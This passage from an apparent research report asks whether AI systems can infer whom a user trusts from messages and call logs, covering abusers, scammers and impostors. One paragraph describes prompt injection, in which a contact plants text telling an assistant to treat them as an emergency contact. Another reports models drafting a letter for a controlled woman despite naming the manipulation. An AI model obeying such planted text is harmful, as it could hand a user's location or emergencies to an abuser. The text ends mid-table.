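The pairs with the most mutual friends trusted each other least. People with long friend lists tend to have many mutual friends even if they hardly know each other, so an assistant that counted only mutual friends could mistake popularity for trust.

The researchers then fitted separate equations for senders with few friends and senders with many. All three Facebook measures were associated with sending more in the first group, but only being tagged in a photo was associated with it in the second. Bapna and colleagues suggest that a photo is a sign of an offline friendship, which helps distinguish strong ties from weak ones in a long list of friends.

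The contrast between the two types of sender is uncertain. The estimated effect of mutual friends was larger for senders with many friends (2.44, compared with 0.019 for the others), but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. The study had only 77 completed games, which came from about 26 senders if each game was one sender's decision about one friend, as the published statistics suggest. With so little data, a real association can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

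The game may also have measured things other than trust. Sending a friend $10 gave the friend $30, so a generous sender might have sent everything without caring whether any came back. Bapna and colleagues acknowledge that kindness and attitudes to risk could have affected the results. The stakes were also low, since players could lose only money the researchers had just given them.

### Models trained on trust itself

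A model can also learn directly from people's answers about trust. In *NADAL*, Bati and Singh (2020) tried to predict from records of calls, texts and Bluetooth contact whether participants said they would ask another person for help in sickness, a hundred-dollar loan or babysitting.

The basic version of their model used 23 features for each pair. Only three described contact between the two people: the amount of calling, texting and Bluetooth contact. The other 20 described individual phone habits, such as how a person's activity differed between weekdays and weekends. The full model, a neural network, added six features about two other people connected to the pair.

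Bati and Singh tested the model on two data sets, which differed greatly in how common trust was.

| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the test | 882 | 3,949 |
| Pairs labelled as trusting | 129 (14.6%) | 54 (1.4%) |
| Accuracy of always answering "no trust" | 85.4% | 98.6% |
| NADAL's accuracy | 62.1% | 94.6% |
| NADAL's AUC | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Highest AUC of the other models | 0.69 | 0.82 |

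NADAL was less accurate than always answering "no trust" because Bati and Singh had balanced the training data, which made the model much more likely to predict trust. Unlike some of the phone studies described earlier, they kept the real proportions in the test data. AUC is more informative than accuracy here, and it was high on the second data set.

Even there, an assistant that acted on the predictions would make many mistakes. An accuracy of 94.55% on 3,949 pairs means about 215 errors. If NADAL found all 54 trusting pairs, every error was a case of false trust, and its precision was 54 out of 269, or 20%. If it missed any of the 54, its precision was even lower. So at least about four out of five people it flagged were people the participant had not said they would rely on. The same calculation for the first data set gives a precision of at most 28%. A stricter threshold would reduce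 false trust, but the model would then miss more of the people whom participants did trust.

Because many of the features describe individuals, a model may also learn from phone habits which people are generally more trusting. This would raise its score without helping it to choose among one person's contacts. Hanna's own habits are the same whichever contact her assistant is considering, so the assistant can't use them to work out whether she trusts her sister more than her landlord. Bati and Singh also give one set of results for each data set, with no separate scores for sickness, loans and babysitting, so their results don't show whether phone data predict one of these kinds of trust better than another.

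Trapp and colleagues tried a much simpler rule, based on six measures of contact that included the number of calls, the number of messages and the total length of calls. For each measure, they set a threshold that 95% of the contacts whom participants trusted least with sensitive information fell below. The threshold for the number of calls, for example, was 13. The rule flagged anyone who exceeded at least one threshold. The researchers compared the people it flagged with those whom participants had marked as favourites in their phone's address book.

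| Participant's rating of trust | Flagged by the rule | Marked as a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (strongly agree) | 42.3% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 10.6% | 5.3% |

If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as trust, the rule's precision was 62%. Trapp and colleagues emphasize that over 80% of the flagged contacts had a rating of 3 or higher, but 3 is the middle of the scale and hardly amounts to trusting someone with a secret. They also set the thresholds using the same contacts on which they tested the rule, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.

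By the same standard, 80% of favourites were trusted. Marking someone as a favourite, which users probably did just to make calling easier, was better evidence of trust than six measures of how much the two people communicated. But favourites aren't enough on their own. Only 97 of the 188 participants had marked any, with an average of about four each, and 11% of the favourites had one of the two lowest ratings. The study also can't show how well either method would recognise someone like Hanna's neighbour, who writes twice a year, because participants rated only people who appeared in their logs, which typically covered about three months.

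### Confiding in people who are not close

People often confide in others they are not close to. In *Weak Ties and the Core Discussion Network* (2013), the sociologist Mario Small surveyed about 2,000 American adults, asking with whom they discuss important matters. Respondents did not consider 45% of the people they named to be important to them. Researchers had long asked this question and had often assumed that people answered with their closest friends and relatives.

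Small later interviewed 38 graduate students for the book *Someone to Talk To* (2017). The students often confided in someone because that person had been through something similar or was simply there when they wanted to talk. They sometimes avoided close friends and relatives, whose reactions or expectations could make a conversation harder.

Small's finding and the correlation of 0.80 between closeness and trust can both be true because people have many more contacts they aren't close to. Suppose someone has 50 contacts and is close to five of them. If they confide in 40% of their close contacts and 4% of the others, they will confide in two close contacts and 1.8 others on average. They are ten times as likely to confide in any given close contact as in any given other contact, but 47% of the people they confide in are not close to them.

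An assistant that infers trust from closeness can hardly avoid missing some of the people its user trusts. Suppose Hanna is waiting for a biopsy result and has told only her running partner, who once waited for one too. A model of closeness would probably rank her sister higher, which would be right as a general judgment. But if the assistant therefore told her sister about the appointment, it would reveal something Hanna had deliberately not told her. The assistant would also have trouble identifying the running partner as the person Hanna confided in, because they spoke in a park and the conversation left no record.

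Confiding in someone is a narrow form of trust. It can be safe to tell a stranger on a train about a divorce because they don't know anyone else involved, but that doesn't make them a good emergency contact. An assistant that finds a confidential conversation therefore shouldn't infer that the user trusts the other person in general.

### When only one person sees a friendship

Most studies of tie strength ask only one of the two people, but Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016) asked both in *Are You Your Friends’ Friend?*. 84 students on the same course scored one another from 0 ("I do not know this person") to 5 ("One of my best friends"), with 3 meaning "Friend", and guessed the score each of the others would give them.

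In 94% of cases where students called someone a friend, they expected that person to call them a friend too. But only 413 of the 775 friendships, or 53%, were mutual. In five other friendship datasets that Almaatouq and colleagues analysed, between 34% and 53% of friendships were mutual.

These figures appear to count pairs of people, because the number of mutual friendships is odd, and counting each person's answer separately should give an even number. An assistant would need to know how often the friends a user names would also name the user. Each mutual pair contains two answers naming a friend, both of them returned, and each one-sided pair contains one. In the student survey, 826 of 1,188 answers were returned, or 70%. The same calculation gives between 51% and 70% for the other data sets. So if Hanna calls someone a friend, the friendship is more likely to be mutual than the original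 figures suggest, but she could easily be wrong about several of her friends.

The scores that two people gave each other correlated at only 0.36. This probably understates how much people agree, because the calculation left out all the pairs in which neither person saw the other as a friend, and those pairs largely agreed. Closeness also gives some indication of whether a friendship is mutual. In one of the other data sets, the average score on a scale from 0 to 7 was 4.7 in mutual friendships and 3.9 in one-sided ones.

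Whether a one-sided friendship is a problem depends on the decision. If the assistant is inferring whom Hanna would trust with her location, only her own feelings matter, because trust doesn't have to be mutual. If it is looking for someone to drive across town at night, that person's feelings about Hanna matter more.

An exercise experiment gives some support for this. Participants' phones measured their activity, and they had "buddies" who could see their progress or earned money from it. Almaatouq and colleagues compared the types of friendship among 76 participants. Activity increased more when the friendship was mutual, and also when only the buddy regarded the participant as a friend. When only the participant regarded the buddy as a friend, there was no statistically reliable effect. However, the difference between the estimates for the two kinds of one-sided friendship (0.31 and 0.15)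 could be due to chance. Encouraging someone to exercise is also very different from helping them in an emergency.

An assistant that reads only Hanna's messages can see who writes first and who replies, but not whether her college friend has ten closer friends or her running partner is as warm to everybody. Almaatouq and colleagues predicted which friendships were mutual with an AUC of 0.81 from the number of friends two people shared, and 0.85 from ten measures of the network. But they built that network from the answers of everyone in the group. One person's account contains only a small part of this information, and collecting the rest would mean reading other people's data.

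### How far to believe the ratings

In the student survey, the scores students gave others had a correlation of 0.95 with the scores they expected to get back. Students seem to have guessed how others felt about them mainly by assuming the feeling was mutual. A person's closeness rating may therefore be good evidence of their own feelings but much weaker evidence of the other person's.

When participants in the phone survey said that somebody wanted the best for them, they may partly have been reporting how much they liked that person. The correlation of 0.75 between closeness and trust in good intentions would then be weak evidence of anyone's actual intentions.

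Inconsistent ratings also limit how well any model can score. If ratings of closeness have a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect prediction of how close people felt would account for only 80% of the variation in their ratings. The 53% that Gilbert and Karahalios achieved would be about two-thirds of that maximum. Researchers could estimate the maximum by asking participants to rate some friends again a few weeks later, though real changes in a friendship would look like inconsistency.

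Hanna's own answers are imperfect, but they are still the best evidence of whom she trusts. The assistant can reduce careless errors by asking about a specific situation and letting her correct her answer later.

### Trust ratings on websites

Much of the large, separate literature on "trust prediction" uses websites whose users publicly rate one another, so it may be less help to an assistant than its name suggests. *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) used Epinions, a product-review site where people could list the reviewers they trusted and distrusted. Its method predicts a missing rating from the existing ones. For example, if Anna trusts Ben's reviews and Ben trusts Carla's, that is some reason to expect Anna to trust Carla's.

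In *Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks* (2010), Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg tried to predict whether one person's rating of another was positive or negative, given that a rating existed. They used data from Epinions, votes on who should become a Wikipedia administrator, and the technology news site Slashdot, where users label each other friend or foe.

On these sites, trusting someone mostly means valuing their reviews, comments or edits, and the two people may never have met. Excellent advice on cameras doesn't show that a reviewer would keep a secret. The methods also need a public network of ratings, which Hanna and her contacts don't have. She hasn't labelled her landlord friend or foe, and her assistant can't see whether her sister trusts her neighbour. Even with such ratings, assuming that trust passes along a chain would be risky for social delegation,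 because Hanna may trust her sister with her diagnosis but not her sister's husband.

Later work has similar aims. *C-DeepTrust* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents trust prediction as a way to support decision making, spread information and promote products in online social networks. A shop that recommends a product through the wrong person loses a sale, so it can accept error rates that would be unacceptable in an assistant that gives out a home address.

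### Whether the trust is deserved

The evidence so far concerns whom people trust, or say they trust. To study trustworthiness, researchers have to observe how people act when someone relies on them, and they have far less evidence of this kind.

The investment game provides a little evidence about whether trust is rewarded, because the receiver chooses whether to return money. In the Facebook version, senders sent an average of $6.38 and receivers returned an average of $10.23, so trusting a friend usually paid off. Bapna and colleagues found that each additional wall post was associated with a return about 59 cents larger, but mutual friends and photos were not associated with larger returns. This result is based on even less data than the results about trust, because only one of each sender's three friends made a decision. Receivers also knew that a friend would see what they returned,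 which may have made them more generous.

Bapna and colleagues summarize two other experiments with somewhat different results. Edward Glaeser and colleagues (2000) found that people who had more social connections to each other, or had been friends for longer, were both more trusting and more trustworthy, which suggests that closeness is a reasonable clue to how someone will behave. Christine Binzel and Dietmar Fehr (2013) had people in a poor district of Cairo play with friends and with strangers. Players based their trust on how trustworthy they expected the other person to be, but their expectations were no more accurate for friends than for strangers.

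Both findings can be true. Friends may return more than strangers on average, even if people can't tell which of their friends will return the most. A model that learned from Hanna's answers would then learn her useful tendency to prefer friends, along with her mistakes about particular friends.

To do better than Hanna, an assistant would need to learn from outcomes, such as whether a friend repaid a loan or turned up as promised. Her messages probably contain some of these, but only for people she already trusted enough to ask. They may show that her cousin repaid £50 in March, but not whether her landlord would have done the same, because she has never lent the landlord money.

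## When the most frequent contact is the wrong person

People often have a lot of contact with someone who frightens, exhausts or deceives them. These relationships can look the same as close ones in message and call records, so a model that treats frequent contact as a sign of closeness will mistake some harmful people for trusted ones. More records won't necessarily correct the error, because the harmful person will probably appear often in those too.

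### Google Buzz

Google ran into this problem in February 2010, when it launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail. Buzz gave users a ready-made list of people to follow and be followed by, based on whom they emailed and chatted with most. A spokeswoman told MIT Technology Review (2010) that Google did this because it didn't want users to have to build their networks from scratch.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later accused Google of deceiving its users. According to the FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011), Google had promised to use Gmail users' information only to provide email. The FTC also alleged that Google didn't adequately tell people who joined Buzz that their most frequent email contacts would be public by default. Thousands of people complained, and the contacts they worried about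 included former spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors. The news agency AP (2010) wrote that Google quickly learned that people's most frequent email contacts "are not necessarily their best friends".

The best-known complaint came from a woman who blogged under the pseudonym Harriet Jacobs about surviving rape and abuse by her husband. Geek Feminism's *Who you speak to and where you are* (2010) quotes her as saying that she used her private account mostly to email her boyfriend and her mother. Her third most frequent contact was her abusive former husband, followed by his friends and people who wrote to her blog. Most of her readers were nice, but the few hostile ones wrote the most and so became frequent contacts.

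She feared that all these people could now read comments she had shared with her boyfriend in Google Reader, a service for following news and blogs. She had never had reason to hide her location or workplace from her boyfriend. MIT Technology Review reported that her former husband and his friends had automatically become her followers. The press report *Critics Say Google Invades Privacy With New Service* (2010) said only that her followers "may have included" him. Two days after its original post, Geek Feminism added that Google had told her that Reader had not shared her protected items, despite appearances. The disclosure she feared may therefore not have happened, but Google did not dispute in its reply that her former husband ranked third.

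The top of that ranking predicted closeness fairly well, since two of the first three people were her boyfriend and her mother. Average accuracy would hardly have revealed the danger. Google said it had found no problems when it tested Buzz on 20,000 of its own employees. If employees could follow only one another in that test, few of them would have found a former spouse among their followers.

### Partners and relatives who demand contact

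Jacobs had already left her husband, but an abusive relationship that continues can leave even stronger signs of closeness. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) describes coercive control as long-running abuse in which one partner watches the other, cuts them off from other people and sets rules for them, leaving them less and less free to act. Much of this abuse now takes place through phones and online accounts, and tracking a partner's location is among the most common forms of monitoring.

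Suppose a man insists that his girlfriend text him when she gets to work, at lunch and before she goes home, and that she answer him at once. Their messages will be frequent, regular and evenly balanced, with fast replies. If he also calls in the early hours to check that she is at home, the log will include the kind of calls that helped Kqiku and Reinhardt's model classify relationships. He probably knows her family and appears in her photos. These features show that the two are deeply involved in each other's lives, but not whether she is free to stop answering.

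Isolating her would raise his score further. Suppose she exchanges 200 messages a month with him, half her total, and 200 with everyone else. If he gets her to drop her friends and her other messages fall to 50, his share rises to 80% although he writes no more than before. The friends who could have helped her also fall in the ranking because she has lost touch with them.

What she writes may be misleading too. Chang and colleagues tested how language models respond to a woman who has refused to share her location with her boyfriend. She now wants help writing him a letter to apologise, say how much she loves him and promise to do what he says. If she sent it, an assistant that later read her messages would find a warm declaration of love. The trust classifier built by Choi and colleagues relied partly on positive words and expressions of empathy, so it might well score the letter highly.

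Abuse by people close to the victim is common. *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of people aged 16 and over experienced domestic abuse in the year to March 2026, including 11.5% of women and 7.6% of men. Overall, 7.9% were abused by a partner or former partner and 2.8% by a family member. These figures cover physical, sexual, emotional and economic abuse as well as controlling behaviour. They don't show how often the abuser was in touch, so we can't use them to estimate how many abusers would rank first in a victim's messages, but they do show that the problem isn't confined to a few unusual cases.

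In the most serious cases, the people an assistant would be most likely to alert are the source of the danger. Partners or family members killed about 47,000 women and girls worldwide in 2025, according to United Nations figures in Global Issues' *Five women killed every hour by partners or family members* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025* reports that this was around 60% of all intentional killings of women and girls. The share for men was much lower, at 11% in 2024, according to UNODC's *137 women and girls killed every day by intimate partners or family* (2025). The German broadcaster DW reported that the UN's 2025 report also found that such killings often follow controlling behaviour, threats and harassment.

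### Demanding relatives and colleagues

Most unwelcome contact is much less serious. People stay in touch with a critical mother or an exhausting colleague because family duty or a job requires it. In *Difficult People*, Offer and Fischer (2018) measured how common such ties are among 1,146 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, aged 21 to 30 or 50 to 70. In response to six questions, participants named the people they socialised with, confided in, asked for advice, got practical help from, would turn to in an emergency, and gave help to. In response to a seventh, they named the people they "sometimes find demanding or difficult".

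In response to the seventh question, participants named about 15% of the people in their networks as difficult. They also named most of these people in response to at least one of the other six questions, so these were active members of the network and not just enemies or nuisances. Close relatives were especially likely to be both difficult and active.

| Relationship | Younger group: difficult and active | Older group: difficult and active |
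|---|---|---|
| Mother | 24% | 29% |
| Sister | 30% | – |
| Wife | 27% | – |
| Father | – | 24% |
| Female romantic partner | – | 28% |

(The dashes mark figures that Offer and Fischer don't single out.)

Mutual friends wouldn't help a model recognise these ties. In a subsample, Offer and Fischer found that difficult people were more likely than others to know most of the participant's network well, particularly if they were close relatives. A model that counts mutual friends would therefore tend to raise their scores.

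But a difficult person can still be trusted. Of the people participants would ask for help if seriously ill or injured, 15% in the younger group and 11% in the older group were also difficult. About 10% of confidants were too. *They Drive Me Crazy* (2020), a later study of difficult ties, found that having a difficult partner was less strongly linked to low well-being if the partner was also supportive. An assistant that took every complaint about a mother as a sign of distrust would exclude some of the people users rely on most.

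The direction of help may matter more than irritation. Participants were particularly likely to find the people they supported difficult. In the older group, a parent whom the participant helped had a 25% chance of being both difficult and active, compared with 8% for other relatives they helped. An elderly father who rings his daughter four times a day because he can't manage alone would rank very high in her call log. She may love him and trust him completely, but he could not drive to the hospital. An assistant looking for someone to help her could mistake his calls, which show how much he relies on her, for evidence that she could rely on him.

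In the younger group, a workmate had a 15% chance of being named only as difficult, more than twice the chance for people who weren't workmates. People can't easily stop answering a manager they dislike. But Offer and Fischer did not collect call logs or count messages, so their study can't show how often a difficult person would rank first by frequency of contact.

### Scammers who write every day

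In a romance scam, a stranger pretends to fall in love with the victim over weeks or months and then asks for money. The scam depends on making the victim feel close to the scammer, so it also produces the traces that closeness leaves. The features that models use allow an estimate of how highly they would score a scammer, but this is weaker evidence than a test on victims' phones would be.

Suppose Hanna met a man online eight weeks ago. They exchange about 20 messages a day, and each starts half the conversations. Her sister still calls every Sunday, and the neighbour who has her spare key hasn't written in that time.

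| Over eight weeks | Man met online | Sister | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and calls | 1,120 | 8 | 0 |
| Days with contact | 56 | 8 | 0 |
| Imbalance (0 = each starts half, 0.5 = one starts all) | 0 | 0.5 | – |
| Friends in common with Hanna | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The man does best on every measure except friends in common. That measure can help detect a scammer, because someone who invents an identity can't easily acquire the victim's friends. But a real new boyfriend might also have no friends in common with Hanna after eight weeks, because a friendship network takes time to reflect a new relationship. A rule strict enough to exclude the scammer would also exclude many honest new partners.

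Asking Hanna wouldn't help either, because she trusts him. If she rated her contacts for a study, she might give him 95 out of 100, and a model that predicted 95 would be exactly right by the study's standard, even though he doesn't deserve her trust.

### Impostors and borrowed accounts

An assistant can correctly infer that a person trusts a contact but fail to notice that an impostor is writing in that contact's name. Suppose Hanna trusts her cousin with money, and the cousin has always repaid her. If someone takes over the cousin's account and asks for a transfer, the request appears to come from someone she has good reason to trust. An assistant that recognises trusted contacts more reliably therefore makes their accounts more useful to thieves.

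Most of the features described so far are useless against an impostor, because they summarise months or years of contact. If Hanna and her cousin have exchanged 200 messages, one more changes the total by half a percent. A sudden change in style might be a warning, but someone with access to the account can easily imitate the old messages with a language model. Software can also imitate a person's voice from recordings, so a familiar voice on the phone is no longer good evidence of who is calling.

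An impostor may not need access to a trusted contact's account. Suppose a stranger messages Hanna from an unknown number, claiming to be her cousin with a new phone. An assistant that automatically merges duplicate contacts could add the number to the cousin's entry and then attribute the cousin's history to the stranger. But an assistant that never merged entries would treat the real cousin as a stranger after every change of phone.

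People also use each other's accounts for innocent reasons. In the Facebook study by Gilbert and Karahalios, a neighbour usually wrote through her three-year-old son's account. Couples share phones, and adult children answer messages for elderly parents. An assistant that treated every unusual sender as a criminal would raise many false alarms.

A controlling partner may also write or speak in the user's place. In interviews cited by Chang and colleagues, Australian service providers who support migrant and refugee women said that perpetrators who interpreted for their partners could control what the police and health services were told. Similarly, a partner who has the user's phone may have written some of "her" warm replies to him, and he could use it to tell the assistant that she is fine.

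### After a breakup, an estrangement or a death

A record can also mislead because it is out of date. Hanna exchanged thousands of messages with her former partner until the spring. A model that adds up all her messages will rank that person near the top for years, even if the relationship ended badly. Some users of Gilbert's *We Meddle* complained of the same mistake.

The danger doesn't necessarily end with the relationship. The ONS found a statistically significant increase in domestic abuse compared with the previous year, which resulted from abuse by former partners. (It believes that part of the increase is real, but changes to the questionnaire may have affected its size.)

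An obvious remedy is to count older messages for less. Suppose a message loses half its weight every h months. If Hanna used to exchange a messages a month with her former partner and still exchanges b a month with her sister, and both rates had been steady for a long time before the breakup, the former partner's total falls below her sister's after

t = h × log₂(a / b) months

If she exchanges 500 messages a month with her former partner and 8 calls or messages a month with her sister, the logarithm is about 6. If messages lose half their weight every three months, the former partner outranks her sister for about 18 months after the last message. Halving the weight every month shortens this to about six months, but it also reduces the weight of people who rarely write. The neighbour's message from six months ago would then count for 1/64 of a new one, instead of a quarter. No choice of h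 would make an assistant forget the former partner quickly and the neighbour slowly, because the calculation uses only the dates and numbers of messages.

Two people may stop writing to each other because they have quarrelled, because one of them has died, or because they have moved in together and no longer need to. In the last case, they may be closer than ever. A language model could often infer the reason from the messages just before the silence, since people write about moves and funerals. But the messages may not show the reason if a couple argued in person or a family shared the news of a death by phone.

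After her grandmother dies, Hanna may still feel close to her and reread her messages, so a high score may still describe Hanna's feelings correctly. But her grandmother can't answer an emergency alert, and the phone company may have given the grandmother's number to someone else, who would then learn that Hanna is in trouble.

Estrangement can leave a one-sided record. If a father writes every week and his daughter never answers, their messages are as unbalanced as the calls between Hanna and the sister who always rings first. But Hanna picks up and talks, which a call log shows through the length of the calls. Message counts alone wouldn't distinguish a daughter who has cut her father off from one who reads his messages happily and rings him afterwards.

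### Raising a score on purpose

A controlling partner or needy relative gets a high contact-frequency score without trying, because the relationship involves frequent contact. If people know that an assistant uses these scores to decide who learns the user's location or gets a door code, some will try to raise their own.

The simplest way to be counted as a trusted contact is to make contact more often. Under the rule that Trapp and colleagues tested, slightly more than one call a week was enough. If unanswered calls count, the phone's owner doesn't have to pick up. Jacobs's hostile readers had become frequent contacts just by writing to her often, without knowing that any ranking existed.

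Features that depend on the user's own behaviour, such as replies and outgoing calls, are harder for someone else to inflate. They would probably exclude a stranger who sends a hundred unwanted messages, but they offer little protection against someone who can frighten or charm the user into replying. A commenter on Geek Feminism's post believed that Buzz already counted only contacts the user also wrote to. If so, the requirement did not exclude Jacobs's former husband. Former couples may have to write to each other about money, property or children.

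A contact could also use wording to influence an assistant that reads messages. They could write "you know you can always count on me" often enough for a language model to treat it as evidence of trust, or send a message telling any assistant that reads it to treat the sender as an emergency contact. Security researchers call the second tactic prompt injection, where a program follows text as an instruction when it should only read it as information. A count of messages isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, so letting an assistant read the messages adds this risk as well as useful evidence.

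Someone could also lower another person's score. If a jealous partner keeps writing that Hanna's sister gossips and can't keep a secret, the assistant may come to rate the sister as less trustworthy. Hanna's polite replies could look like agreement. This would add to the effect of isolation, because the sister would lose contact with Hanna and also get a lower rating from the assistant.

### How often the closest contact is dangerous

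One counterargument is that most people's close contacts are safe. In the ONS figures, more than 90% of people did not experience domestic abuse in the year covered. If everyone has five close contacts and each victim has one abuser among them, only about 2% of close contacts are abusers. An assistant that ignored closeness because of this risk would send many alerts to people who don't care or can't help.

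However, the risk is not the same at every moment. An assistant contacts somebody when something seems to be wrong, and abuse is one of the things that can be wrong. Suppose that the top-ranked contact is abusive for 5% of users, and that these users are four times as likely as others to go silent for a day. The share of alerts that would go to an abuser is then

(0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95) = 17%

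Both assumptions are illustrative. A person may also go silent because of a flat battery or a fall, and a controlling partner might still get help for them in those cases. But if abuse makes emergencies more likely, the share of abusers among all close contacts understates the risk that an emergency alert will go to an abuser.

The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. An assistant that picks a wrong contact at random in 2% of cases will probably be right on the next attempt. But if it picks a controlling partner because the user messages him most, it will make the same error every time, and each new message to him will count as further evidence for that choice.

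### Detecting coercion from the messages

Analysing the content of messages as well as their frequency is a more promising approach. MIT Technology Review reported that the usability consultant Jared Spool wondered in 2010 whether deeper analysis of email could estimate the intimacy of a relationship or flag worrying connections. Language models can now attempt both. They can recognise an explicit threat, and they may detect that one person repeatedly demands to know where the other is.

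Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, asked four models whether 475 posts from a relationship advice forum described partner violence. The researchers varied the genders in each post to make four versions. When both people were women, a GPT model answered "yes" for 14.8% of the posts, Grok 3 for 16.1%, Gemini 3 for 35.5% and Llama 4 for 40.1%.

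These are not error rates, because nobody had established which posts really described violence. The disagreement still puts a lower limit on the errors. Llama said "yes" to about 190 posts and GPT to about 70, so there were at least 120 posts on which Llama said "yes" and GPT did not. If each post has one right answer, at least one of the two models was wrong about 60 or more posts, or 13%. (Models could also answer "unclear". This calculation counts that as a failure to detect violence, so part of the gap may reflect caution.)

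Changing only the genders also changed the answers. GPT's answer was "yes" for 16.2% of the posts when a woman was writing about a man and 12.2% when a man was writing about a woman, a difference of about 19 posts. In all four models, a "yes" was less likely when the accused was a woman. An assistant with this bias would be more likely to treat a man's abusive girlfriend as a safe contact than a woman's abusive boyfriend.

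An assistant can recognise control and still act as though it hadn't. Chang and colleagues tested the woman's request for an apology letter on seven models in nine languages, varying the boyfriend's reasons and how upset he was. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five sometimes did, and they refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. In one English reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash described the boyfriend's argument as "a form of manipulation" and then drafted a letter saying the woman had decided to share her location.

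The five models also refused more often when the boyfriend claimed to be protecting her, but not when he said an earlier girlfriend had cheated on him. Abusers can therefore avoid some suspicion by presenting themselves as the injured party. Chang and colleagues mention an expert review by Prakash and colleagues (2026) of four models' answers to questions about abuse through technology. Of those answers, 60% lacked critical safety warnings.

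Refusing may not always be right, since a woman may want the letter to calm down someone dangerous while she plans to leave. Chang and colleagues argue that a good adviser would help her think the request through and leave the decision to her. Either way, their test measures how a model responds to a request, not how accurately it identifies abusers among a person's contacts.

Private messages would probably be harder to interpret than the forum posts or the scripted request, because those describe a problem to an outsider, while couples leave out what they both already know. "Where are you?" may be a threat in one relationship and a routine question in another. Victims may also describe control in their partner's terms, as love or worry, and blame themselves for resisting it. Only 7% of women who experience violence report it to the police, according to a UN Women report cited by Global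 Issues, so an assistant that waited for explicit evidence would miss many cases.

Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose 79 of 1,000 users experience abuse by a partner or former partner in a year, as in England and Wales. If a detector found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would flag 63 victims and 92 non-victims. It would miss 16 victims, and only 41% of its warnings would be correct. These error rates are assumptions, and the real ones could be considerably better or worse.

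Scams may be easier to detect in one respect, because the scammer eventually has to ask for something. A request for money from someone the user has never met is a clear warning sign, even after months of affectionate messages. But by then the assistant may have treated the scammer as a trusted contact for months, and the scammer might already know where the user lives.

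## From a score to a decision

Every model described so far gives each contact a score or a label. Before acting on it, an assistant needs to estimate how likely the contact is to be right for the task and how much harm a wrong choice would do. The model's accuracy is not enough to determine either.

### How 87% accuracy becomes 19% precision

Suppose a user has 150 contacts and would want five of them to hear about a hospital stay. Suppose also that a model identifies 87% of the right people (recall) and correctly leaves out 87% of the others (specificity). These numbers are illustrative, and the two rates are probably too high, since the 87.2% from the 2009 Facebook study was for an easier task.

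| | Right people (5) | Everyone else (145) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.35 | 18.85 |
| Not flagged | 0.65 | 126.15 |

The model finds about four of the five trusted contacts and wrongly flags about 19 others, so its precision is 19%. It classifies 87% of contacts correctly, but if the assistant wrote to everyone flagged, about four out of five messages would go to the wrong person.

Finding the fifth person would make recall perfect but raise precision only to 21%, because nearly all the model's errors are among the 145 people who shouldn't hear the news. To reach 90% precision at the original recall, the model could mistakenly flag only about one in 300 of those people, instead of one in eight.

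### One contact or everyone above a threshold

Many decisions need only one person. If the assistant writes just to the contact with the highest score, it can make at most one mistake, and the top of a list is usually more reliable than the average flagged contact. How much more reliable depends on how the scores are spread. If they follow normal curves and the errors are independent, the 87% figures put the average right person 2.25 standard deviations above the average wrong one, which gives these results:

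| Right people among 150 contacts | Share of flagged contacts who are right | Chance that the top-ranked contact is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 84% |
| 1 | 4% | 36% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The same model looks poor or fairly good depending on how the assistant uses it. If the assistant picks the person with the highest score, its success depends on how many suitable people there are. When there are five, it can succeed by picking any of them. When there is only one, it usually picks the wrong person, and it still names someone when nobody is suitable.

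Evidence on top-ranked contacts comes mainly from searches for romantic partners. Backstrom and Kleinberg's combined model ranked the partner first 70.5% of the time, and in Mayer and Mutchler's phone logs the most-texted number was the partner's for over 70% of participants who had one. Longer contact lists make the task harder. Backstrom and Kleinberg's recursive dispersion found the partner for 56% of users with around 100 friends and 33% of users with 1,000, a much smaller drop than the tenfold fall in the success rate of random guessing.

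The measure also worked better for married men (66.7%) than for married women (55.1%). That gap almost disappeared when a family member in first place also counted as correct (75.1% for men and 76.4% for women). The first pair of figures matters when an assistant needs a spouse's signature, but if it needs someone to come to the hospital, a sister may do just as well. Neither study asked users whom they would want an assistant to contact.

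An assistant can also combine the two methods by choosing the top-ranked contact but acting only if that choice is likely enough to be right. The probability required depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

### When to act without asking

Horvitz worked out this problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against that probability. The best option changes where two of these lines cross, first from doing nothing to asking and then from asking to acting as the probability rises.

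For a choice of contact, write p for the chance that the choice is right, B for the benefit if it is right, H for the harm if it is wrong, and a for the cost of asking the user. If the user knows the answer, asking always leads to the right person. Then

value of acting unasked = p × B − (1 − p) × H

value of asking = B − a

Acting unasked is better only if

(1 − p) × (B + H) < a

The left side is the expected loss from not asking. When the assistant is wrong, the user suffers the harm and misses the benefit of a correct choice. Solving for p gives p > 1 − a / (B + H). With a = 1, B = 10 and H = 1,000, the assistant must be more than 99.9% sure to act without asking.

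*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form, one minus the ratio of the cost of involving a human to the cost of an error. It proves that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, provided the model's probabilities are correct.

If the user can't answer, the alternative to acting is doing nothing, which counts as zero. Acting is then better if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or

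p > H / (B + H)

The next table applies both rules to three decisions. The unit is the nuisance of answering one question, and the values are illustrative.

| Decision | B | H | If the user can answer, act unasked above | If the user can't answer, act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
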